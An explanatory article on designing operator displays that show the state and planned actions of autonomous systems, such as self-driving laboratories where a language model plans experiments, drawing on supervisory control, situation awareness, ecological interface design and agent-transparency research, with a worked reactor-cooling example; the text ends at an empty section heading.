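# Interfaces that show operators the state and planned actions of autonomous systems

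## What the operator of an autonomous system has to be shown

An operator interface is the set of displays and controls through which a person supervises a machine. When the machine is autonomous, meaning that software chooses and carries out actions without waiting for each command, the interface has to show the system's state and its planned actions. The state is the current condition of the system's equipment, materials and software. Power stations, aircraft and chemical plants have had such interfaces for decades. Laboratories have begun to need them more recently, because language models now plan experiments that robots carry out.

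An autonomous system holds more state and plans more steps than one person can follow, so an interface designer has to leave most of this information out. Many omissions are harmless, but some remove safety-relevant detail, which is information whose absence could lead an operator to allow harm or fail to prevent it. Such detail is hard to identify before something goes wrong.

### Supervisory control

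Engineers call the operator's work supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, give the term a strict and a broad meaning. In the strict sense, people set a computer's starting conditions, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop by repeatedly reading sensors and acting on the process. The computer has general authorisation to respond to new information on its own. In the broad sense, the computer need only condense data into displays or expand a command into detailed actions. In both cases the supervisor sees and acts through the computer, and so may not know which arrangement is running.

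The report compares the supervisor with a manager, whose staff turn general directions into detailed work and send back summaries. The simplest case is a lift operator who presses the door-open button to override the automatic closing. The supervisor's work is a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the result. The supervisor monitors and makes small adjustments at very short intervals, but applies lessons to the next plan only after long ones. In *Automation*, Sheridan counts diagnosing problems as a separate step before intervening.

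An operator needs different information at different points in this cycle. An operator who is monitoring needs to see deviations, while one about to intervene needs to know which actions are still possible and how much time remains. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues describe this for power grids in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, where a switch may need a cooldown period before operators can use it again. They define a "Last Time To Decide" as the deadline minus the time the action takes to work. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself in twenty minutes and the remedy takes fifteen, the operator has five minutes to choose it.

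Accounts differ on how much a supervisor may change. *Embodied Supervision* (2024) treats supervision as a one-way flow of information from machine to person. The supervisor cannot edit the automation's command and can only take over, which ends the supervision. In Sheridan and Hennessy's account, the supervisor can also adjust set points while the automation runs. Plan approval adds the power to refuse a plan in advance, because the system cannot carry it out until a person accepts it.

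*A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) argues from the supervisor's tasks that an effective operator must know the system's current state and behaviour, as well as the rules in its specification. A display can show the state, but the operator must already know at least some of the rules. For example, a reading of 62 °C means little to someone who does not know what temperature the vessel can withstand.

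### Self-driving laboratories, and an example

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines a self-driving laboratory as one that combines automated equipment with algorithms that use accumulated results to choose the next experiments. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) distinguishes self-driving laboratories, where each result can change what comes after, from robotic laboratories, which run predefined operations.

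Papers differ on how much autonomy the term "self-driving" implies. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) uses it only for full autonomy, with no human intervention, and judges that level an unacceptable operational risk for national facilities shared by many users. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) applies it to five levels, from assisted operation upwards, and argues that laboratories need ways for people to intervene as their systems grow more complex. The wider usage fits practice better. In the campaign described in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), a software agent submitted measurement jobs, interpreted the data, flagged failed experiments and ranked a set of oxidants, all within limits set by people.

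An invented example shows what an operator in such a laboratory faces. A dosing pump feeds reagent into a heated vessel, a jacket cools the vessel and a pipetting robot serves it. A language model plans the work. An interlock, which is a protection that acts automatically when a condition is met, stops the dosing at 70 °C. The instruments give these readings:

| Quantity | Now | Limit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
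| Temperature | 62 °C | 80 °C | 18 °C (8 °C to the interlock) |
| Pressure | 1.6 bar | 2.0 bar | 0.4 bar |
| Cooling in use | 92% of capacity | 100% | 8 percentage points |

Temperature and pressure appear well within their limits, but the cooling jacket is close to its capacity. If the reaction gives off about 9% more heat, the jacket can no longer remove it all and the temperature starts to climb. If the language model's next step is to raise the dosing rate by 10%, and heat output rises in proportion, the cooling demand will reach 101% of what the jacket can deliver. The interlock would stop the pump at 70 °C, but reagent already in the vessel could keep reacting. A screen that displayed "all values within limits" would be correct, but it would omit the cooling load, the one figure that bears on the next step.

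### Four things a display can report

Operators can misread a display that mixes up different kinds of information. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, distinguishes the commands sent to the process, the measurements that come back, and the true state, which he calls "knowable only experimentally". No display can report the true state directly. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research on people working with AI systems, adds that people need an up-to-date picture of modes and plans. Together, these accounts give a display four things to report: measured state, commanded state, active mode and planned action.

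The screen needs to show commanded and measured state separately. For example, if the software sends a stop command to a dosing pump but a relay sticks, the pump keeps running. A screen that takes its status from the command will still show "pump stopped". A flow sensor in the feed line can measure whether fluid is still flowing, but it can fail too. If the screen shows both the command and the measurement, the operator can tell from a disagreement that something is wrong, even before anyone knows which to believe.

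A mode is a setting that determines how the automation responds to a given input or event. The vessel's controller might hold the temperature by increasing the coolant flow in one mode and by slowing the pump in another. At 92% of cooling capacity, increasing the coolant flow would help only briefly, while slowing the pump would help for longer. The readings and the commands so far can be identical in both modes, so an operator who does not know which mode is active cannot predict what the controller will do when the temperature rises.

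The operator can refuse a planned action without disturbing the process because the system has not yet carried it out. Once the command has gone out, stopping the action means intervening in a running reaction, which has its own risks and lead time. Plans, unlike measurements, can also become invalid as conditions change. The language model may have written the dosing step when the jacket was at 70% of capacity, and the list of coming steps will look the same even if that figure has since changed.

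### Situation awareness

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, use the term situation awareness for the understanding a display is meant to give the operator. Mica Endsley gave the standard definition in 1988, which the National Academies quote with its three levels marked. Level 1 is perceiving the elements of a situation, level 2 is comprehending what they mean, and level 3 is projecting their state in the near future. For the vessel, an operator at level 1 has read 62 °C and 92%. At level 2, the operator understands that the jacket has almost no spare capacity, and at level 3, foresees that a higher dosing rate will exceed that capacity.

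A screen of raw readings directly supports only level 1 awareness, perceiving the current state. An experienced chemist may be able to reach level 3, predicting what will happen next, without help, but perhaps not while watching five other vessels. Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* identifies attention and working memory as critical limits on what operators can acquire and interpret. Adding data to the screen can therefore lower awareness.

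The National Academies cite a meta-analysis with 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. This supports situation awareness as a measure, but does not establish that a display that raises it will also prevent accidents. The count of positive studies also does not show how many others found no relationship.

Automation makes it harder for operators to stay aware. In comments to the US standards agency NIST, Endsley warned that people who oversee AI lose vigilance and active engagement, and so lose track of what the system is doing. Speed makes this worse. Where software acts too fast, or on too much data, for manual control, the National Academies do not expect anyone to step in before an error occurs. People can still switch the automation off or change how it behaves, so seeing its plans and limits matters more than seeing each movement.

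### The interface problem in self-driving laboratories

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories from a group of Chinese institutes, states in section 6.5.4 that as laboratories become faster and more capable, the gap widens between the information the system has and what the operator knows. This risks "reducing human oversight to a rubber-stamp function rather than genuine supervision". The framework therefore calls for interfaces that abstract the system's state and plans to a level people can take in, "while preserving safety-relevant detail". Abstracting here means leaving out detail by grouping states or steps.

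*Safe-SDL* names this as a research direction and offers no solution. Its technical proposals are formal limits on the state, controllers that enforce those limits, and a transaction protocol that simulates an action before hardware performs it. An earlier section of the paper gives general advice on displays, which is to highlight anomalies and decision points and suppress routine status information. That advice is not enough for the vessel. A cooling load of 92% breaks no limit, so a filter that hides everything within limits hides it. A designer could add a warning at 90%, but would first have to know that cooling was the quantity to watch.

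The framework's own mathematics makes the difficulty more exact. *Safe-SDL* describes safety with functions h<sub>j</sub>(x) of the state x, one for each limit. Each function is positive inside its limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it, and the state counts as safe when

h<sub>j</sub>(x) ≥ 0 for every j.

For the vessel, the three safety margins are 80 − 62 = 18 °C, 2.0 − 1.6 = 0.4 bar and 100 − 92 = 8 percentage points. A single green light shows only that none of them is negative, and it would stay green at 79 °C. Showing the smallest margin would be better, but degrees, bar and percentage points have no common scale. Pressure has 20% of its limit left and cooling 8%, but the percentage for temperature would differ between Celsius and kelvin. The designer has to choose a conversion, such as the time until each limit is reached at the present rate of change, and that choice determines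 which margin the operator sees. The calculation would still leave out the planned dosing step, because it uses only the present state.

Sheridan and Hennessy described the same trade-off in 1984. They wrote that operators who cannot cope with too many details need summaries, and that the best solution is probably to offer both a summary and a more direct route to the detail. This is less help to an operator who sees a green light and an approval button, and so has little reason to look at the detail. *Humanwashing* (2026) makes a related complaint that describing a human as "in the loop" does little to convey what control or oversight that person has.

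### What each kind of evidence can establish

Designers can use theory to decide what to consider. The abstraction hierarchy, for example, describes a system at five levels, from its purpose down to its physical form, and research on agent transparency examines how well an interface lets an operator understand an agent's intent, reasoning, plans and expected results. Designers can use a theory to explain why the cooling load belongs on the screen, but they have to test whether operators notice it.

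A proof can establish that a simplified display never makes a safe state look the same as an unsafe one, in every case in a model rather than just a sample. The guarantee covers only what the model includes. *Safe-SDL* describes the same limit for model checking, an exhaustive automated search for violations, which covers all input sequences "within the modeled state space". If the model leaves out a blocked coolant line, the proof doesn't cover that failure. A proof about a display also can't show that a tired person will read it correctly.

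Accident reports show that a failure can happen with real equipment and trained crews, and how it happens, but rarely how often, because nobody counts the shifts on which the same display did no harm. They also take a lot of work to use. Sheridan and Hennessy cite a study of nuclear plant failures in which analysts needed nearly 120 hours per event to reconstruct the operators' decisions, and had only four major events to work from. Operators' recollections can be biased, so analysts have to check them against plant records.

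To isolate the effect of a display, researchers need to give comparable operators different screens and the same faults. Simulators make this possible but are less realistic. Participants face emergencies more often in experiments than they would on the job, so they may respond differently. Sheridan and Hennessy object to using untrained students in studies of decision making, and report an estimate that people need at least 100 to 400 hours of experience to develop typical control strategies. They consider laboratory and simulator results inconclusive until someone validates them on real systems or at least full-scale simulators.

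Usage logs from systems in service record how many plans people approved, how long they took, and how often they stopped the machine. One would expect a very high approval rate if the plans were good, but also if nobody read them, and the log alone is not enough to tell which was the case.

A system description written by the system's builders can establish that an interface exists and what it displays. This is useful in a field with few deployed examples, but the builders' belief that the interface keeps operators informed needs separate evidence. *Safe-SDL* draws on such descriptions of existing laboratory software and leaves empirical results from deployment to its future versions.

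## Theories of how to describe the state of a system

The simplest kind of operator display, which gives every sensor its own indicator, can make the system's state hard to see. *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1990) illustrates this with an imaginary person who ties their shoes by typing commands to two robot arms. The person cannot see the shoes and instead watches 15 meters, which give the x, y and z coordinates of the shoe, both laces and both arms. Anyone using these meters would struggle to notice that a lace had snapped.

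An operator of the example vessel would have a similar problem with separate dials for temperature, pressure, coolant flow and coolant temperature. The operator could calculate the cooling load from those readings, but only if they knew the formula and had time to use it. Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, and his colleagues developed a method for deciding which derived quantities, such as the cooling load, to show on the screen.

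### The abstraction hierarchy

Rasmussen's group began studying the reliability of nuclear plant equipment in the 1960s and soon found that it had to consider the operators too. *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) describes reviews of 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents, in which the errors that caused accidents arose when operators met situations that designers had not anticipated. Designers usually choose a set of faults and work out what an operator needs to diagnose each one, but this procedure cannot cover faults they did not anticipate.

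The alternative is to describe the relationships that hold between a plant's variables when it runs as intended. For example, liquid flowing into a tank must either flow out or raise the level. Operators at the Texas City refinery could not see this balance on their displays in 2005. Vicente and Rasmussen call these relationships constraints and argue that a fault breaks at least one of them. An operator can spot the break only if the screen shows every variable in the broken constraint. Since nobody can know in advance which constraint will break, Vicente and Rasmussen conclude that the interface has to represent every constraint relevant to the plant's goals.

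The abstraction hierarchy sorts these constraints into levels. The usual reference for it is Rasmussen (1985), in *The role of hierarchical knowledge representation in decisionmaking and system management*. The number of levels can vary, but analysts of process plants have found five useful:

| Level | What it describes | The example vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Make the product while staying below 80 °C and 2.0 bar |
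| Abstract function | Flows and balances of mass, energy or information | Reagent entering and accumulating; heat released, removed and stored |
| Generalised function | Standard processes, whatever equipment performs them | Dosing, reaction, cooling |
| Physical function | What each component does and can do | Pump rate, coolant valve opening, maximum cooling of the jacket |
| Physical form | Appearance and location | Where the pump stands, where the coolant line runs |

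Each level describes the whole vessel in its own terms. For any item on one level, the level above gives the reason for it and the level below gives the means. For example, the vessel needs cooling because heat has to leave as fast as the reaction releases it, and a valve, a coolant line and a jacket provide that cooling. If an operator starts at the valve, cooling becomes the reason, so the "why" and the "how" depend on the starting point.

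The links can also branch. In 1990 Vicente and Rasmussen built a hierarchy for DURESS, a simulated plant in which two pumps feed two heated reservoirs. Each stream of feedwater adds both water and energy, so an operator who corrects the water level may disturb the temperature, but adjusting the heater does not disturb the level. Similarly, the dosing pump in the example vessel supplies both reagent and, through the reaction, heat. A designer who has drawn the links can see in advance that raising the dosing rate will also add heat.

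Some evidence suggests that operators think in such levels. In *A Model of Human Decision Making in Complex Systems*, Rasmussen and Lind found from event reports and control-room studies that operators reason at different levels of abstraction depending on what they believe the system needs at the time. Vicente and Rasmussen cite further studies in which researchers could map the problem solving of nuclear operators, programmers and electronics troubleshooters onto the hierarchy. People typically started at a high level and narrowed down. The levels evidently fit how experts solve problems, but a different hierarchy might fit the same records equally well.

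### The heat balance of the example vessel

The vessel's trouble becomes visible at the level of abstract function. Ignoring small losses, its heat balance is

C × dT/dt = Q<sub>reaction</sub> − Q<sub>jacket</sub>

where T is the temperature, C is the heat needed to warm the contents by one degree, and the two Q terms are the rates at which the reaction releases heat and the jacket removes it. A temperature controller keeps T constant by adjusting the jacket until the two rates match. As long as it succeeds, the thermometer gives no information about how large those rates are.

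Suppose the jacket can remove at most 1,000 watts, and the contents take 10 kilojoules to warm by one degree:

| Heat released | Cooling in use | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 700 W | 70% | 62 °C, steady |
| 920 W | 92% | 62 °C, steady |
| 1,012 W | 100% | Rising by about 0.07 °C a minute |

The first row shows the heat load when the language model wrote its plan. The last row shows the load after the planned rise in dosing, which is 12 W more than the jacket can remove. Even at that load, the temperature would at first take about 14 minutes to rise by one degree. A real jacket removes slightly more heat as the vessel warms, but reactions also speed up with temperature, and the extra heat they produce often exceeds the extra heat removed. By the time the thermometer shows a clear rise, the controller has no cooling left to apply.

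The balance can also expose a fault that nobody listed in advance. If reagent enters at 0.01 moles a second and each mole releases 92 kilojoules when it reacts, the jacket should be removing 920 W. Suppose it is removing only 600 W and the temperature is still steady. The missing 320 W may be due to about a third of the reagent collecting in the vessel unreacted. If all the reagent that collected over ten minutes then reacted at once, it could release 192 kilojoules, enough to heat the contents by 19 °C and past the 80 °C limit. Meanwhile, the temperature would look normal, and the lower cooling load would look like an improvement.

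### Zooming in on parts

A designer can also divide a system into parts, going from the laboratory to the reactor station, the cooling circuit, the coolant pump and its impeller. *Coping with complexity* (Rasmussen and Lind, 1981) treats this whole-to-part dimension as separate from abstraction. Moving from whole to part changes how much of the system an operator looks at and in how much detail, while moving between levels of abstraction changes the concepts. Going up a level of abstraction removes detail but also adds the principles by which the parts work together. For example, working out a heat balance from pump and valve data requires the principle of conservation of energy.

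Industrial displays mostly follow the whole-to-part dimension. ISA-101, a standard for operator displays that the International Society of Automation published in 2015, describes four display levels. In a laboratory they might be:

- **Level 1, overview:** all the vessels one operator supervises, with their main indicators and alarms.
- **Level 2, unit control:** one vessel, with the readings and controls for routine work.
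- **Level 3, detail:** the vessel's cooling circuit, with each pump, valve and interlock.
- **Level 4, diagnostics:** the coolant pump's motor current, fault codes and maintenance history.

An operator who moves from level 1 to level 4 sees less of the laboratory in more detail, and may see only component readings at every level. A designer can put the cooling load of every vessel on the overview, but using four levels does not by itself lead designers to do so. The two dimensions are easy to confuse because they tend to go together. Rasmussen and Lind observe that people who consider a whole plant usually think in terms of production, and people who consider a component think about hardware.

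The distinction matters most when an operator is looking for a cause. In Vicente and Rasmussen's example of a broken television, a repairer who has traced the fault to the power supply function can ignore every component that does not serve it. A repairer using a diagram organised by location would check nearby components, which may have nothing to do with the fault. Rasmussen and Lind therefore propose displays with links based on purpose. Operators go up a level to judge the consequences of a disturbance and set priorities, and down a level to find its cause or other equipment that could perform the same function.

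### Skills, rules and knowledge

The hierarchy specifies what a display should contain but not what it should look like. To decide its appearance, Vicente and Rasmussen use Rasmussen's account of how people control their behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is practised movement that needs little conscious control, such as pouring from a flask. Rule-based behaviour is a known action triggered by a familiar cue, such as slowing the pump when the temperature passes 65 °C. Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning from an understanding of how the system works, which people need when no rule fits.

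Skills and rules rely on perception, which is fast and takes little effort. Reasoning is slower, and its errors can be larger. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment in which the psychologist Egon Brunswik had people estimate size either by eye or by arithmetic. More people got the exact answer with arithmetic, but the arithmetic answers had over ten times the spread.

People rely on familiar cues when they can, even in unusual situations, and a cue can stop being valid without looking any different. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators judged the amount of coolant in the system from the level in one vessel, the pressuriser. This worked in normal operation but misled them once steam formed in the system.

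Rasmussen and Vicente, in *Coping with human errors through system design*, argue that better training cannot remove such errors, because many of them come from the way people learn and from interference between the rules they already know. Interfaces should reduce that interference and help people recover from their mistakes. Their approach, ecological interface design, takes its name from a branch of psychology that studies how people perceive what their surroundings allow them to do. The 1992 paper sets out a principle for each kind of behaviour:

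- **Skill:** operators act directly on the objects on the screen, for example by dragging a valve setting, and the display groups its elements in the same way as practised movements combine.
- **Rule:** each constraint has one consistent visual cue, so that a cue cannot look the same when its meaning has changed.
- **Knowledge:** the display presents the abstraction hierarchy itself, so that operators can reason from the screen instead of from memory.

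The DURESS display shows how this works. Its mass balance follows the equation

ρ × dV/dt = W<sub>in</sub> − W<sub>out</sub>

where V is the volume of water, ρ its density and the W terms are the flows in and out. On the screen this becomes a funnel. The width of the top edge is the inflow, the width of the bottom edge is the outflow, and the height is the volume. When the flows match, the side of the funnel is vertical. When they differ, its slope gives the rate at which the volume is changing, and the operator can see this without calculating anything.

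A funnel for the example vessel's heat would have a vertical side at both 700 W and 920 W, because heat in equals heat out each time. To reveal the problem, the designer would have to mark the jacket's 1,000 W maximum on the funnel's bottom edge. That maximum belongs to the level of physical function, so a display of the balance alone would not show it. This supports the principle of showing all the levels together.

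Vicente and Rasmussen also claim that designers can determine a display's content by analysis and need experiments only for its form. This claim seems too strong, and researchers have also used simulators to test the content.

### Exceptions only, or constraints always in view

Section 4.4 of *Safe-SDL* recommends suppressing routine status, which is nearly the opposite advice. *Safe-SDL* argues that data streams that need continuous monitoring overload operators and make them less vigilant, while showing less keeps them engaged for situations that are really new. It cites no experiment for this advice, but the concern is old. Rasmussen and Lind describe control rooms with thousands of instruments and hundreds of alarms, and repeat a description of work in highly automated plants as "99% boredom and 1% horror".

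Designers can also leave out data according to the task. In Mitchell and Miller's operator function model, they break the operator's job into functions, tasks and actions, and select the data each one needs. Designers have applied the model to manufacturing and satellite control. Vicente and Rasmussen accept that it suits predictable work, but object that designers cannot use it to prepare a display for a disturbance nobody foresaw.

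The same objection applies to displays that show only exceptions, which would hide both the 320 W of missing heat and a cooling load of 92%. An empty screen also looks the same whether the process is healthy or the exception filter has failed.

People also tend to overlook what they cannot see. Vicente and Rasmussen cite experiments in which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people diagrams of the ways a system could fail, with some causes missing. People tended to ignore the missing causes, though less so when told to consider causes outside the diagram. Technical experts showed the same tendency. In Smith's study of management decisions, people with a deliberately incomplete diagram did worse than people with no diagram. None of these people was monitoring a live process, but the results suggest that operators may treat a filtered screen as complete.

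Rasmussen and Lind also leave irrelevant details out of each display and have operators call them up when needed. The dispute is about which information a designer may hide. In Rasmussen and Lind's approach, the vessel's screen could hide the number of pipette tips left in the robot, but it would keep showing the heat released, the heat removed and the jacket's maximum.

This works well for one vessel. An operator with 40 vessels would need some way to rank their heat balances, which brings back the problem of deciding what counts as an exception. Ranking by remaining cooling capacity would put a vessel holding steady at 92% of its cooling capacity near the top, while a temperature alarm would miss it. But this ranking would not catch the vessel with the missing heat, because its cooling load has fallen, so the ranking would also need a measure of imbalance.

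### Objections and replies

No single instrument measures the cooling load, so software has to calculate it, for instance from the coolant's flow and temperature rise. With 0.022 kilograms of water a second and a rise of 10 °C, the jacket is removing about 920 W. If one of the two coolant thermometers is wrong by 1 °C, the calculation gives 828 W or 1,012 W, and the screen shows 83% or 101% of capacity. Vicente and Rasmussen concede that, because sensors are noisy and models inexact, a display of constraints will show small violations even in normal operation. They leave open how well operators would cope with this. They add that sensors cannot measure some variables at all, although software can sometimes estimate them from others.

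One reply is that a heat balance helps operators catch bad sensors. If the heat expected from the dosing rate disagrees with the heat the jacket removes, something is wrong with the process or the instruments. Operators cannot tell that a thermometer is faulty from its reading alone. The balance does not show whether the process or an instrument is at fault, so operators also need to see the raw readings. They need to know the uncertainty too, because with a possible error of 1 °C in the coolant's temperature rise, a gap of less than about 90 W means very little.

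Another objection is that the analysis takes a lot of work, because analysts have to gather the constraints from manuals, interviews and observation, then check the result with experts. Rasmussen and Lind answer that the functions of a plant form a closed set, while the possible alarm patterns are practically infinite. They also find that the basic concepts at each level vary little between systems. A laboratory could therefore reuse one heat balance for every experiment and change only the figures for each reaction.

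Ecological interface design suits laboratories less well than power stations. It works only where designers know the constraints, as Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge, and a self-driving laboratory may run a reaction because nobody yet knows how it behaves, including how much heat it releases. Vicente and Rasmussen also assume experienced operators who use one interface for one process. If the chemistry changes every week, operators have less time to learn what a normal display looks like.

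*Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* uses examples from power plants to argue that the hierarchy has both conceptual and methodological problems. Some of the confusion may arise because the levels have been used to describe different things. In 1985 Rasmussen used them to structure a decision maker's knowledge, while the DURESS hierarchy describes the plant itself. An analyst who asks operators how they think may therefore arrive at a different hierarchy than an analyst who works from the engineering drawings.

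The original method describes the plant but not its controller, which is its most serious gap for autonomous systems. In 1990 Vicente and Rasmussen stated that the hierarchy does not explicitly represent any controlling agent, even though they listed heavy automation as a feature of the systems they had in mind. They considered this an advantage because a description with no built-in strategy leaves operators free to choose their own. But the hierarchy in the table does not distinguish between the two modes of the example vessel's controller.

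The 1981 version of the abstraction hierarchy already included some aspects of automation. Rasmussen and Lind placed control objectives at the level of functional purpose, information flows at abstract function and control loops at generalised function. Aviation researchers later mapped an automatic flight control system, and the energy management principles behind its design, onto the hierarchy. This was not straightforward, and they had to search for a workable interpretation of the levels.

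A designer could extend the vessel's hierarchy in the same way. The controller's purpose is to hold 62 °C, its abstract function is the flow of information from thermometer to command, and its generalised function is regulation, which it can achieve through either the coolant valve or the dosing pump. The display could then show the active mode by highlighting the link to whichever of the two is in use. The language model's plan is harder to place because the hierarchy contains the possible actions, and a plan is one sequence of them. Vicente and Rasmussen note that an analyst can trace such a sequence through the hierarchy, but the hierarchy does not supply the sequence.

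## Theories of how to describe what a system plans to do

An operator who sees only the steps of a plan can check that their order is sensible. To judge whether the plan suits the vessel as it is now, the operator also needs to know the plan's purpose and its assumptions about the state of the plant. US military research on people who supervise robots has produced two accounts of how to show this information.

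### Three levels of agent transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, propose a model of agent transparency, in which an agent is software or a robot that chooses its own actions. Their model borrows Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, but uses them to sort the information an interface gives about the agent. For the planned dosing step, the three levels might read:

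- **Level 1, the agent's state, goals and proposed actions:** "Raise the dosing rate by 10%, to finish the run by 17:00."
- **Level 2, its reasoning and the constraints it considered:** "The jacket is at 70% of capacity and can take the extra heat."
- **Level 3, the outcome it expects, with the uncertainty:** "Cooling load will be 77%, or 67% to 87% allowing for sensor error."

The jacket is now at 92%, so the level 2 line is out of date and the level 3 forecast is wrong. An operator can catch the mistake at level 2 by comparing the stated 70% with the current reading. At level 3 the same mistake produces a reassuring number, and the range around it allows only for sensor error, so it excludes the true figure of 101%.

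Chen and colleagues treat the three levels as separate aspects of transparency, so an interface need not show all of them. They suggest that the proposed action and its expected outcome may be enough in an urgent situation. That seems right when the forecast uses current data, but for the vessel, showing only those two would remove the only line that exposes the error.

The model also draws on a way of building agents from beliefs, desires and intentions. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes how such an agent can explain an action by either a goal or a belief. For example, a boy opens a window because he wants to see who is outside, or because he believes someone is there. "To finish by 17:00" is a goal explanation, and it could be true without helping the operator, who needs to check the belief about the jacket. Agents of this kind usually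 keep a log of their beliefs, and software can select an explanation from it. Language models are not built this way, and whether a language model's stated plan matches its actions is a separate question.

Operators may also know things the agent does not. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an agent that plans around three constraints, one of which no longer matters. An operator who can see the constraints can tell the agent to ignore the outdated one. If the screen shows only the finished plan, the operator may never realise that a better plan was available.

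### Trust, workload and uncertainty

Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to raise trust. An operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. They want people to accept good proposals and override bad ones, and they distinguish five outcomes:

| Agent's proposal | Operator's response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts it | Proper use |
| Correct | Overrides it | Disuse |
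| Wrong | Accepts it | Misuse |
| Wrong | Overrides it with a correct alternative | Proper disuse |
| Wrong | Overrides it with another wrong action | Error |

Designers of approval screens can easily forget the last row. If an operator senses that a 10% rise in dosing is too much and enters 9% instead, the cooling load would still reach 100.3% of capacity. To choose a better value than the agent did, the operator has to see the 8 percentage points of spare cooling capacity as well as the proposal.

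More information also gives operators more to read, and Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise as a result. Software can offset some of this by doing calculations for the operator, such as projecting a plan's outcome. Graphics can also help. Chen and colleagues describe a fuel display, proposed by Kilgore and Voshell, in which a grid of blocks represents a vehicle's full tank. Coloured blocks show the fuel each plan would use, and a red line marks the level at which the vehicle has to refuel. If a new plan would take the fuel below that level, its blocks cross the line.

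The same idea would work for the jacket. A bar that ends at 100 could show the 92 points of cooling in use, plus another 9 for the planned step that would extend past the end. This would add the effect of a plan to the ecological display, which shows only the present balance. To avoid the earlier mistake, the software would have to redraw the bar from current readings. The operator would also need to distinguish a proposal from a decision. A prototype control station for unmanned vehicles shows the difference by drawing a possible route as a dashed line, which becomes solid once the operator confirms it.

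Forecasts are harder to display because people misread probabilities. A rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the same change expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks like a fivefold improvement. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges and graphics over bare probabilities. For military use, they also recommend describing outcomes by the chance of success, because people take more risks when they think in terms of losses.

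That last advice may not suit a laboratory. If a laboratory ran 50 steps a day, each "99% likely to stay within limits", it would exceed a limit every two days on average, even though that wording sounds like permission to proceed.

### Other ways to divide the information

*Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) divides what a robot should convey into four models. The intentional model covers what the robot is for and how it generally behaves, including when it might override a person. The task model covers its current goal, progress, capabilities and errors. The analytical model covers how it reaches decisions, and the environment model covers the conditions around it. Lyons adds two models about the human side, covering the division of labour and the operator's condition, such as fatigue.

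This division is useful because it separates what operators can learn beforehand from what they need on the screen. Lyons suggests teaching the intentional and analytical models in training. An operator who already knows that a robot locates emergencies from satellite images and ground sensors can distrust its conclusions after learning that someone has compromised the sensors. The screen then only has to show which sensors are working. In a laboratory, though, an update to the language model could change how it plans and make the training out of date.

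Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, return to three levels of transparency but fill them differently:

| Information | Chen and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Lyons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state of the agent | Level 1 | Level 1 | Task model |
| Current goal | Level 1 | Level 2 | Task model |
| Reasoning and constraints | Level 2 | Level 2 | Analytical model |
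| Proposed actions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Task model |
| Predicted outcome | Level 3 | Level 3 | No separate model |

The level numbers can mislead a designer who moves between papers, because their definitions differ. Li and colleagues recommend levels 2 and 3 while people are planning and brief level 1 cues during execution, especially when time is short. Their level 1 display shows that the pump is running at its set rate but omits the coming increase, which Chen and colleagues include in level 1. Anyone comparing experiments on transparency levels has to check what each screen contained.

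Li and colleagues stay closer to Endsley, who classes anything about the future as projection. Chen and colleagues treat a proposed action as a fact about the agent's present intentions. Chen and colleagues' approach seems safer for plan approval, because even the most basic display then includes the plan the operator is approving.

### Grouping commands into tasks and goals

All three accounts assume that someone has already put the plan into units a person can read. A laboratory robot works from much smaller ones. Suppose the language model wants to compare twelve catalysts and has the pipetting robot transfer each one from a stock bottle to its own vial. Each transfer takes six axis moves: across to the bottle, down, up, across to the vial, down and up. A designer can show this work at four levels of detail:

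| Unit | What the screen shows | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Compare twelve catalysts | 1 |
| Task | Transfer catalysts to vials 1–12 | 1 |
| Transfer | Transfer catalyst 1 to vial 1, and so on | 12 |
| Axis move | Across, down, up, and so on | 72 |

At the task level, one line replaces 72. It also states the purpose of the moves, which is hard to infer from the moves themselves. Lyons gives the example of a rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. The hovering makes sense if the operator knows the robot has reached the "identify life signs" phase of its mission, and suggests a fault if the robot should be returning to base. Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019) describe an underwater vehicle whose operator can ask why it is spiralling upwards. The system answers that the vehicle needs a GPS fix.

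Li and colleagues similarly sort tasks into strategic goals, tactical sequences and operational actions. They advise designers not to mix levels within one cue. A line such as "Compare catalysts, lower arm 40 mm" would leave the reader unsure what to judge.

Grouping by task can hide how tasks affect each other. The robot may be reaching over the vessel while someone changes a filter there, but neither task would look like a problem on its own line. Hastie and colleagues want a plan display to show the plan's general course, the risk of conflicts between robots and people, and an estimate of each robot's state throughout the plan, such as its battery charge. They also want supervisors to be able to choose between plans, modify them, or approve only part of one.

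Partial approval matters more as groups of commands get larger. An operator who can only accept or refuse a whole plan might have to refuse twelve harmless transfers to stop one doubtful command, which gives them a reason to let the doubtful command through.

### Steps that should stay visible

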